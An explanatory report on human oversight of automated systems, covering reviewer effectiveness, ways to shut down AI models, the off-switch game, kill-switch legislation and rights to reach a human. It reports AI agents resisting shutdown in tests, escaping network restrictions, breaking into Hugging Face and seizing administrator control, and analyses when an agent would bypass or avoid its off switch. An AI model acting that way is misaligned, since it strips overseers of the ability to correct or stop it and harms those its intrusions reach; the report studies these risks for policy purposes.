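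Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a $350 bill for a blood test that confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. Cigna had refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, though documenting one would generally have required a test. An outside doctor then read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid, seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal such a refusal.

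Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. In later objections, which ProPublica published with its own replies, Cigna said it had passed any savings on to clients and did not use the process for all claims. Two Cigna members sued over the practice in California that July, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*.

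### Five reviewers and 10,000 decisions

A company can unintentionally make reviews hurried by employing too few reviewers. For example, if five reviewers work seven hours each and have 10,000 automated decisions to check, they have an average of 12.6 seconds per decision.

Suppose 400 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong. The reviewers catch and correct 30% of those, or 120. They also wrongly overturn 1% of the 9,600 correct decisions, or 96. A full day's work by five people therefore reduces the number of wrong decisions by only 24, from 400 to 376.

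Now suppose the company selects 1,000 doubtful-looking cases that contain 200 of the errors. Reviewers have 126 seconds per case. If they catch 70% of the errors and still make 1% of the correct decisions wrong, they fix 140 errors and introduce 8. The third column shows the result if the company picks the 1,000 cases at random instead.

| | All 10,000 cases | 1,000 selected cases | 1,000 random cases |
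|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per case | 12.6 | 126 | 126 |
| Errors among the cases reviewed | 400 | 200 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions fixed | 120 | 140 | 28 |
| Sound decisions spoiled | 96 | 8 | about 10 |
| Net improvement | 24 | 132 | about 18 |
| Wrong decisions left | 376 | 268 | about 382 |

Most of the gain comes from choosing the right cases, but even a selection slightly better than random can beat reviewing everything. With these catch and spoil rates, the 1,000 reviewed cases need to contain only 48 errors, compared with 40 in a random sample.

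The weakest assumption is that reviewers given ten times as long per case will catch 70% of errors instead of 30%. None of the experiments above establishes that. The method also leaves 200 errors among the 9,000 cases that nobody reads, so the people affected still need a way to appeal.

### What an assessor should measure

The easiest figure for a company to report is the override rate, the share of decisions that reviewers change. In the invented example, reviewers who check everything change 216 of 10,000 decisions, or about 2.2%. A team that overturned 216 decisions at random would have the same override rate, but would fix about 9 errors and reverse about 207 correct decisions. A team that changed only wrong decisions could also report 2.2%, after fixing 216 errors.

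A falling rate is just as hard to interpret, because the software may be improving or the reviewers may be getting tired. An assessor should question a rate that stays at zero for months, but needs other figures to explain it.

Time per case is the easiest of these measures to collect. A very short time, such as 1.2 seconds for a medical file, shows that a proper review was impossible, but a longer time does not prove that the review was good. The assessor should ask for the whole distribution rather than the average. An average of 12.6 seconds could mean that reviewers spent two seconds on each of 9,000 cases and 108 seconds on each of the other 1,000. Time is also a poor target, because a reviewer can meet a minimum by leaving the file open without reading it, and more time does not always mean fewer mistakes. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made fewer mistakes in 33 seconds with a clear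 summary than in 39 seconds with a log.

The assessor can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting some, as airport security does with images of weapons, and making sure none of them takes effect. Someone outside the company should choose the errors, because the choice largely determines the score. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and only 8% in another. The test also needs enough errors to give a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 15 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 43%. If they catch 60 of 200, the range narrows to about 24% to 36%. The errors should be roughly as rare as real ones, so a reliable test may take weeks.

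Harmful overrides are harder to count, because someone has to know which decisions were sound. The assessor could ask experienced specialists to decide a random sample of cases again, without showing them what the software or the first reviewer concluded. In the invented example, this would show that only 120 of the 216 overrides, or 56%, were right. The assessor should also break the results down by gender, nationality and similar characteristics, because reviewers may favour some groups.

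One part of reviewers' independence is independence from the software. An assessor can test this by giving two similar groups of reviewers the same files with opposite recommendations. Suppose reviewers refuse 75% of the loans when the software recommends refusal, but only 40% when it recommends approval. The difference of 35 percentage points is then due to the recommendation alone. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, the recommendation influences reviewers less if they record their own answer before seeing it.

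An assessor should also check whether reviewers are independent of whoever benefits from the decision, by asking who sets their targets and what happens to those who often disagree with the system. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases each had handled, which gave them a reason to hurry.

### Redesigning review or doing without it

A review system that does badly on these measures can be redesigned. Gaudeul and colleagues want clear guidance on when to override, feedback on whether past decisions were right, and checks on overrides. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for an integrated system to replace reliance on individual overseers. There is some evidence that redesign could work, since better approval screens reduced mistakes and programmers improved after seeing their results. A lending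 case study by the German research institute HIIG found human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases, which supports giving reviewers fewer, harder cases.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, is more sceptical. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm. The overseer may then become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Green proposes that an agency should first have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then have a chance to reject the agency's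 plan.

The better response depends on the kind of error. A fault that affects every decision, such as a model that marks women down, is easier to find by testing the model on thousands of cases than by asking a recruiter to notice it in one. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, removing gender from the model did more than warning people about it, although removing gender and nationality together reduced the lending model's accuracy from 92% to 85%. But no test before release would have found Ana's broken scanner, because someone had to read the maintenance log to find it.

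For an AI agent, a firm rule can sometimes replace the human decision. In Yan's study, "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered, while people who had chosen "ask" let most of the overreaching actions through. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that violate the user's instructions. It cut the share of cases in which one agent acted unsafely from 43.3% to 5.0% and blocked few legitimate tasks. Such rules work only if the software correctly recognises what an action does. In simulations, Yan's classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered.

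Other uses may deserve a ban, especially if nobody can ever find out whether a decision was wrong. If police detain someone because software predicts that he will commit a crime, no reviewer can later check whether he would have. An assessor could not test reviewers by planting a known error either, because nobody knows the right answer. The EU AI Act bans predicting that a person will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or personality traits, but it allows software that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts about the person's involvement in crime. The police can therefore keep using such tools if an officer makes a real assessment, so it is important to test what the officer does.

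## Building and ordering a shutdown

When a reviewer rejects one bad decision, the software keeps running, and an agent may take thousands more actions before anyone checks its work again. Stopping the whole system is sometimes safer, but this only works if a developer built an off switch before the emergency and someone is willing to use it.

### What there is to stop

People can stop one action, one account, one capability, every running copy of a model, or the training of a new one. Each kind of stop takes different preparation. In the earlier example, a dental practice's purchasing agent ordered 50 cases of gloves instead of 50 boxes.

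To stop that one order, the software company needs a checkpoint outside the model, in the program that carries out the model's instructions. The program can hold the order until someone releases it. Once the order is sent, only the supplier can cancel it.

The company could also suspend the practice's account. This is easy if the company runs the model on its own servers, because every request arrives with an account name or key. But the agent may have set up a monthly glove order on the supplier's website, and that order will continue after the agent has stopped. The practice has to cancel it and change any passwords the agent had access to. A customer who means harm can open another account unless the company verifies its customers' identities.

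Disabling a capability leaves the rest of the service working. If the capability comes from a tool, such as a payment system or a web browser, the company can disconnect the tool. A capability of the model itself, such as writing code that breaks into computers, is harder to disable. The company can filter out requests for it, but a filter will miss some, and retraining the model takes longer than most emergencies last.

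To stop every running copy of a model, the developer needs an up-to-date list of the servers that run it, including those of cloud companies that resell it, and a way to halt them all. Speed is important because 1,000 agents that each act every two seconds could take 300,000 more actions during a ten-minute shutdown.

Training is technically the simplest to stop. The developer halts the run and saves the unfinished model so that training can resume later. No customers depend on the model yet, but expensive chips sit idle while rivals catch up. One reason to stop is that models in training may already be acting as agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot.

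The company made that decision itself. Florida's attorney general then asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing any model without approval from an independent third party. Tom's Hardware doubts that such an order would have force outside Florida, because the state law behind the request provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state".

Companies that use agents need their own shutdown switch, because they will often notice a problem before the developer does. Most seem to lack one. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, so it has an interest in a high figure.

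### Copies that nobody can recall

All these methods depend on controlling the computer that runs the model or something the model needs, such as a password. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. The weights are ordinary files, and a copy works without contacting the developer, who has no list of the people who downloaded it. The developer can take down the original download and withdraw the licence, but existing copies will still run. The same is true of stolen weights and weights that an agent has copied to an outside server.

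The largest open models need powerful servers, which many users rent from cloud companies. A government could order those companies to stop hosting a particular model, but the companies would first have to recognise it among their customers' files, and the order would not reach companies abroad or people with their own servers.

Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". This is a good objection to any promise that a switch could stop AI in general, but it is weaker against a switch for one company's most capable model, if that model runs only on servers that the company or its partners control. The developer of an open model can prevent its use only before publishing it, and so has to rely on testing before release instead of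 an off switch.

### The off-switch game

An off switch is also unreliable if the system can disable it. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used game theory to study when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch enabled.

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot wants only what is good for the human, but is unsure whether a particular action would help. It moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, which gives the human no chance to intervene. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

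Suppose the robot's action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who can always tell good actions from bad will allow the good ones and stop the bad ones, so the robot does best by deferring, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

If the odds are instead 90% and 10%, and the human chooses wrongly 20% of the time, acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The human allows a good action 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8. The robot does slightly better by ignoring the human, even though its only goal is still the human's benefit.

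Deferring is better than acting at once only if the harm the human prevents outweighs the good they block. Here the human prevents 0.1 × 20 × 0.8 = 1.6 of harm but blocks 0.9 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.8 of good. At these odds, the robot should defer only to someone who errs less than about 18% of the time. At the original odds, it should defer to anyone who errs less than about 43% of the time, because its best alternative is to switch itself off and achieve nothing.

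Real people come close to the stricter limit. At the 90% odds, deferring to someone as accurate as the volunteers who used Hossain and colleagues' best approval screen is worth about 7.2, barely more than acting at once.

But the robot may be overconfident. If it believes the odds are 90% when they are 60%, it will act at once and lose 2 on average. Deferring to the same human, who errs 20% of the time, would have gained 3.2 on average. The robot therefore bypasses the human when it most needs correcting.

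Later work generalised the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. The robot's best strategy then sometimes involves avoiding shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational.

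All three papers assume a robot that wants what is good for people. No developer can currently guarantee this, so it would be unwise to rely on a model's willingness to stop. The switch should be installed on equipment the agent has no credentials for and operated by staff whose approval it cannot forge. This precaution is realistic, since OpenAI's agents had gained administrator control of a shared software store by early July 2026.

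### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. No federal law yet requires developers to keep a shutdown capability. The bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse.

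Lieu's office has posted a draft dated 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It sets two thresholds:

- **Computing cost.** Developing the system must have taken computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices.
- **Revenue.** A company that operates the system and offers it to others, for example as an online service, must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

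Both thresholds may leave out dangerous systems. When cloud prices fall by half, a developer can use twice as much computing power before it reaches $100 million. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, and a model released in 2026 would have earned nothing in 2025. Unless the test counts a company's models together, which the draft does not make clear, it would exempt each new model when people know least about it. A company that only publishes weights for download may also be exempt, because the draft refers to hosted services and "similar" mechanisms. The Department of Homeland Security could fix these problems, since it would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, but this would also give it considerable power to decide whom the law covers.

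Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The draft does not list the ability to stop training. The department would have to issue the binding rules within 90 days, but its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would not be due until 180 days after enactment. Companies might therefore have to build these controls before the department publishes the standards.

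Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would order a company to act, and the company would carry it out on its own servers. Officials would not have a switch of their own. This avoids creating a single government control that a hacker could misuse, but it relies on the company's cooperation and on its switch working. After the company confirms that it has complied, the department would have to check, for example by an audit or inspection.

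### Slowing a system down before stopping it

Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes and check prescriptions for dangerous combinations. The same model also runs agents for other customers, and some of these agents start breaking into computers. A complete shutdown would stop the break-ins but also end the hospital's prescription checks. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight and cause economic harm if officials triggered it too aggressively.

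The bill's answer is a graduated response. The department would have to consider requiring companies to build in several lesser measures:

- slowing the system's responses, limiting users' access or reducing its computing power;
- disabling one capability;
- suspending the system;
- moving the services that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

In the hospital's case, the developer could disable the agents' ability to run programs and keep the text functions running. If that failed, it could move the hospital to last year's model, which may be less accurate or have the same flaw but would probably be better than having no model. The hospital would still need to know in advance which services depend on the model, and to have practised working without it.

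The draft protects such users less than this list suggests. The department must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, but the section on emergency orders does not repeat this requirement. It requires only that an order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A shutdown could meet that standard and still do more damage in hospitals than the incident. Congress could correct this by requiring officials to weigh the harm from the shutdown as well.

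### When the government could give an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of four events would qualify as a covered incident if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses.

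1. Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

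Only the second sets a minimum level of harm. Omitting a minimum from the others makes sense if the purpose is to act before people die, but it makes the fourth very broad. A customer-service agent that hands out refunds to improve its own ratings is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. A Homeland Security secretary who wanted to punish an AI company for political reasons could probably find something similar at any large developer.

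Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve a real emergency. He also expects companies to meet the government's minimum standard and then stop competing on safety. This prediction is less convincing for a shutdown capability, because no federal standard exists now and the Kiteworks figures do not suggest that competition has led companies to build that capability.

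Supporters can reply that the government already intervenes without a law written for that purpose. Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used an export law to delay the public release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of their hacking abilities. A specific statute would at least state the grounds for an order and how to challenge it.

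The bill provides two ways to challenge a shutdown order. One is to ask the secretary to reconsider, which a company must do within 48 hours. The secretary then has five days to answer, after which the bill treats the request as refused. The order remains in force throughout, so a company could spend a week under a mistaken order before receiving a refusal. A company at the revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in about $9.6 million in a week, and the bill provides no compensation.

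The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order. The draft leaves the court its ordinary power to suspend the order while it considers the case. This review is the strongest protection against political misuse because the judges do not answer to the secretary. But judges may be reluctant to let a system restart when intelligence officials say it is dangerous. The draft also sets no end date for an order and does not require the secretary to lift it once the danger has passed.

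A company that receives a shutdown order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the data the system recorded about its own operation. Investigators could then examine the model that caused the incident, and the company could not destroy the evidence. Keeping the weights also makes a shutdown reversible, so a company that wins its appeal can restart the same model. But the dangerous model still exists, and a thief or careless employee could restart it too.

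### The bill and the attack on Hugging Face

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, but it might not have applied to that attack. The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability, and the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes structured testing.

The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were outside OpenAI's environment. But the draft also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI could reply that the agents were working on test tasks throughout.

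Excluding tests makes sense because researchers deliberately provoke models into hiding things or resisting shutdown, and they would do less of this if every success could lead to an emergency order. A narrower exclusion, covering only conduct whose effects stay inside the test environment, would still protect that work. An attack on another company would then count even if it began in a test.

The thresholds would cause further difficulty. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, so it probably excludes the unreleased model. Whether it covers GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on how officials applied the revenue test to a new model.

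OpenAI might also deny that this was a loss of control. Thierer says the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that agents recognised the attack as outside their task, but the argument could still work in court because OpenAI had told the agents to hack.

Even if the bill had clearly applied, a shutdown order would have come too late, because OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended. The bill then gives companies 15 days to report an incident once they become aware of it. OpenAI could have stopped the tests itself when its staff saw the first warnings, before the attack began, but it did not understand what the agents were doing. Requiring a company to maintain a shutdown switch does not give it that understanding.

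### The Emergency Button bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy's bill would require companies selling advanced models in the United States to install a kill switch but let them decide when to use it.

A company-controlled switch removes the danger that a hostile official will shut down a company for political reasons. But it leaves no remedy when the company misjudges the situation, as OpenAI did in June, or hesitates because a shutdown would be expensive. It is most useful in an obvious emergency that also threatens the company.

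On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the committee as another delay. The bill can still advance, but it must now go through the slower ordinary process.

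Paul's example confuses stopping a large model with stopping a product built on it, and a well-drafted law could separate the two. The developer can stop the model even if the prescription checker built on it has no emergency switch of its own, but the checker needs a fallback for when that happens. Paul's complaint would be much stronger if the law defined "advanced" models broadly enough to include the checker itself.

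Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a different House bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the order in the AI Kill Switch Act, that power could halt a model's development before its release and before any incident.

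### SB 1047 and what California kept of it

California nearly enacted a shutdown requirement in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, would have required developers, before training a covered model, to have a way to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". The final version defined this as stopping the training and operation of the model and any modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them. Developers of open models would therefore not have had to shut down copies outside their control. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut off a customer's training run.

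SB 1047 required a shutdown capability but gave no official a special emergency power to order its use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", according to Time's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which also uses a threshold of $100 million in computing costs.

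SB 53, a compromise that Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing safety incidents, but not to have a way to shut down their models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one version of the bill would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but not to have that ability.

After the summer's attacks, Newsom returned to the idea of requiring a kill switch, which he had vetoed. In September 2026, he gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend ways to do so, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

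### The shutdown authority in California's new report

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes requiring developers to be able to shut down their models and giving the government power to order a shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the requirement as "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting models down. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would work with cloud companies on plans to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent experts would test the plans regularly and check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

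Such tests would address the weakness that the off-switch game reveals, as well as more ordinary failures. A useful drill would measure how long the last copy took to stop, and check for passwords that still worked and programs that agents had left running elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for an inspection only after an emergency order, so a faulty switch could go unnoticed until it was needed.

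The developer would be the first responsible for containing a problem, and the state could step in if the developer could not or would not. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the system. A shutdown order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it.

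Unlike the federal test, this one would let officials act on a threat before an incident happened, when a shutdown does the most good. But they would need stronger evidence of a more serious danger than the AI Kill Switch Act requires for an unintended goal, so they could not shut down the agent that gave away refunds.

The report also answers some objections to the federal bill. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, so they could not shut down a whole model if suspending a few accounts would be enough. They would have to withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance. These rules would make it easier for a court to recognise a political or excessive order, but officials would still have to judge the threat quickly, with information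 that comes mainly from the company.

The events of July show how difficult that judgement could be. Even if a 48-hour reporting rule had alerted California before the attack, OpenAI could have told officials that it had taken the software store offline and contained the problem. The company did not yet understand the warnings, so officials would have struggled to find compelling evidence of a catastrophe. More realistically, the rule might have led them to ask questions before the tests resumed.

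California's power to order a shutdown would have limits similar to those of any off switch. According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable, and it treats a complete shutdown as a last resort. But OpenAI, Anthropic and several of their competitors have their headquarters in California, so the state could give an order to the people who control the servers even when the servers are elsewhere.

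None of this is law yet. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reported on 26 November that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation, which he wanted lawmakers to pass before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, which would leave them about two weeks of the 30 days he set. If they miss that deadline, the task will pass to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law".

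## Keeping humans reachable and AI services available

When a company shuts down an AI system or locks a customer out of it, the customer needs to reach a person but may find only another automated system. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, companies use chatbots to save the cost of employees, and customers lose time on problems that a person could have settled in five minutes.

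### What a duty to offer a human must specify

The borrower in the earlier example, who is locked out of the service she uses to repay her loan, might have a payment due the next day. If the law required only "human contact", her lender could comply by printing a postal address on its website, and a letter would arrive too late. A useful duty has to specify how she reaches someone, how long she may have to wait, and what that person can do for her.

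A way to reach a human matters because people often need help when the usual channel has failed. The White House's *Human alternatives consideration and fallback*, a chapter of a 2022 policy document, describes an unemployment system in Colorado that required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone. The system offered no readily available human alternative, so many people could not get their benefits.

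Waiting time depends mostly on staffing. If a lender receives 60 calls an hour and each takes six minutes, it needs at least six people answering the phone. If a fault locks out thousands of borrowers and calls rise to 300 an hour, it needs at least 30. The lender can pay for staff who are idle most of the time, let borrowers wait, or call them back later. A rule that sets no limit on waiting time leaves that choice to the lender.

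The easiest requirement to forget is that the human a person reaches must have the authority to override the system. In another case from the White House chapter, hospital software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's and denied her pain relief. She tracked down the cause and spoke to doctors, but they were afraid to override the system. A borrower who gets through to someone in two minutes is in much the same position if that person can only read from a script.

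### Comparing the rules

The chapter is from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which covers human reviewers' authority better than any of the laws that followed. Under the Blueprint, if a human overrules an automated decision, the organisation should enter the new decision throughout the system and undo the consequences of the old one. For the borrower, that would mean restoring her login and cancelling any late fee. The Blueprint also calls for immediate help where a delay would cause harm and for published figures on average and maximum waits, but it sets no waiting time in minutes. It recommends that people be able to opt out of automated systems, but only "where appropriate". The Blueprint was never binding and is now on an archived government website.

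Spain's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025) bans large companies and providers of certain basic services from using automated answering as their only form of customer service. A customer must be able to ask for a person at any point in a call or chat. A customer dissatisfied with that person can ask for a supervisor, who must normally take over during the same conversation or call back the same working day. The company may not hang up because the wait has become too long, and it must prove that it complied.

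The Spanish time limit is ambiguous. Companies must ensure that 95% of requests for a person are answered "on average" in under three minutes. This could mean that 95 of every 100 customers each wait less than three minutes, or that the average wait among those 95 is under three minutes, which is a much weaker requirement. Under the second reading, a company would pass if 60 of them waited one minute and 35 waited six, because the average would be about 2 minutes 50 seconds.

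The law also ties customer service hours to business hours, which for an online business are the hours when customers can buy. A large web shop that takes orders all night therefore seems to need people available all night. The law took effect on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to the law firm Monlex (2026). The preamble still mentions six months, but the operative text gives companies twelve.

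The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) would require a company that uses AI for customer service to disclose this at the start of the conversation and, if the customer asks, to transfer her "immediately" to a person in the United States. The bill does not define "immediately", so a company might comply by putting her straight into a long queue. It also does not give the person who takes over the conversation any particular authority.

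Much of the bill is about jobs, and it would cut off federal grants to companies that move call centres abroad. Mitchell (2025), in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support*, reports that industry analysts expect the bill to create more problems than it solves. Senators introduced the bill in July 2025 and sent it to committee, and LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2495* (2025) lists no action after that. It faces the same early January deadline as the other federal bills.

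California has gone further than Congress. Assembly Bill 1609, which Governor Newsom signed on 28 September 2026, requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or book a call-back within one business day. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also limits time on hold to 15 minutes at a time and an hour in total.

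The limits were stricter at first. In March, the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised a version that allowed five minutes to reach a person and ten minutes on hold in total. CalChamber (2026), the state chamber of commerce, complained that the bill covered even free services and customers temporarily outside California. By May, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1609* (2026) described a "good faith effort" to connect people within 15 minutes. The final law similarly excuses a company that misses the limit after a reasonable effort.

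The Chamber also argued that a fixed limit would push staff to end calls early to reach the next customer. This is a real risk, because a company can measure waiting time more easily than whether staff solved the problem. A rule could reduce this risk by also counting customers who call again about the same problem.

New York City's consumer agency proposed its own rule on 20 October 2026. It would let customers reach a person in a single step, such as pressing a button, without first explaining why. If nobody was free, the business could offer an alternative, such as a contact form or a message with a deadline for the reply. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) reports fines of $525 for a first violation, rising to $3,500 for a third within two years.

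Steven Fulop, who heads a New York business group, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. The single-step transfer partly addresses this because it lets customers decide for themselves. Adam Levitin, a Georgetown law professor, raises a harder objection. According to the National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*, he doubts that staff who must follow scripts or lack authority will solve people's problems.

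The borrower might not benefit from the New York rule if her lender is a national bank. Infobae reports that the rule would not cover national banks or airlines, which are under federal jurisdiction, while the National Law Review treats banks' coverage as unsettled. The rule was still a proposal on 26 November, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), and The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gives 18 December as the deadline for comments.

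| Rule | Status | Reaching a person | Maximum wait | Authority of that person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Blueprint | Never binding, now archived | Easy to find, by any suitable channel | None in minutes; immediate if urgent | New decision must take effect |
| Spain | In force; companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt | On request, at any point in a call or chat | Three minutes "on average" for 95% of requests | Trained, with a supervisor available |
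| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Bill in committee | On request, by voice command if possible | "Immediately", undefined | Not specified |
| California AB 1609 | Law from 1 January 2027 | Clear option on every service channel | 15 minutes, or a booked call-back | Not specified in PYMNTS's account |
| New York City | Proposed rule | One step, no reason needed | None fixed; alternatives if the queue is too long | Not specified in the published summaries |

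The borrower would probably do best with Spain's waiting time and the Blueprint's rule on authority. The Spanish law would also help her by often stopping a company from suspending a continuing service while it deals with a related complaint. If she disputes a charge before the company cuts her off over it, she normally keeps the service until she gets a reasoned answer, unless keeping it running could endanger people or property.

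### How people lose an AI service

That protection could help a subscriber whose AI company wants to suspend her account. It would probably not help if the company withdrew the model she uses, because the rest of her subscription would continue.

This happened to users of GPT-4o, a model that many people liked for its warm manner. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after complaints. Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Such low use is a good reason to retire a model eventually, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI gave only 15 days' notice.

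A company can also cut off one customer while it keeps serving everyone else. In August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to end access for Cursor, a popular programming tool, after its maker was bought by SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, which would give 76 days' notice. Programmers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor would have to change either their model or their tool.

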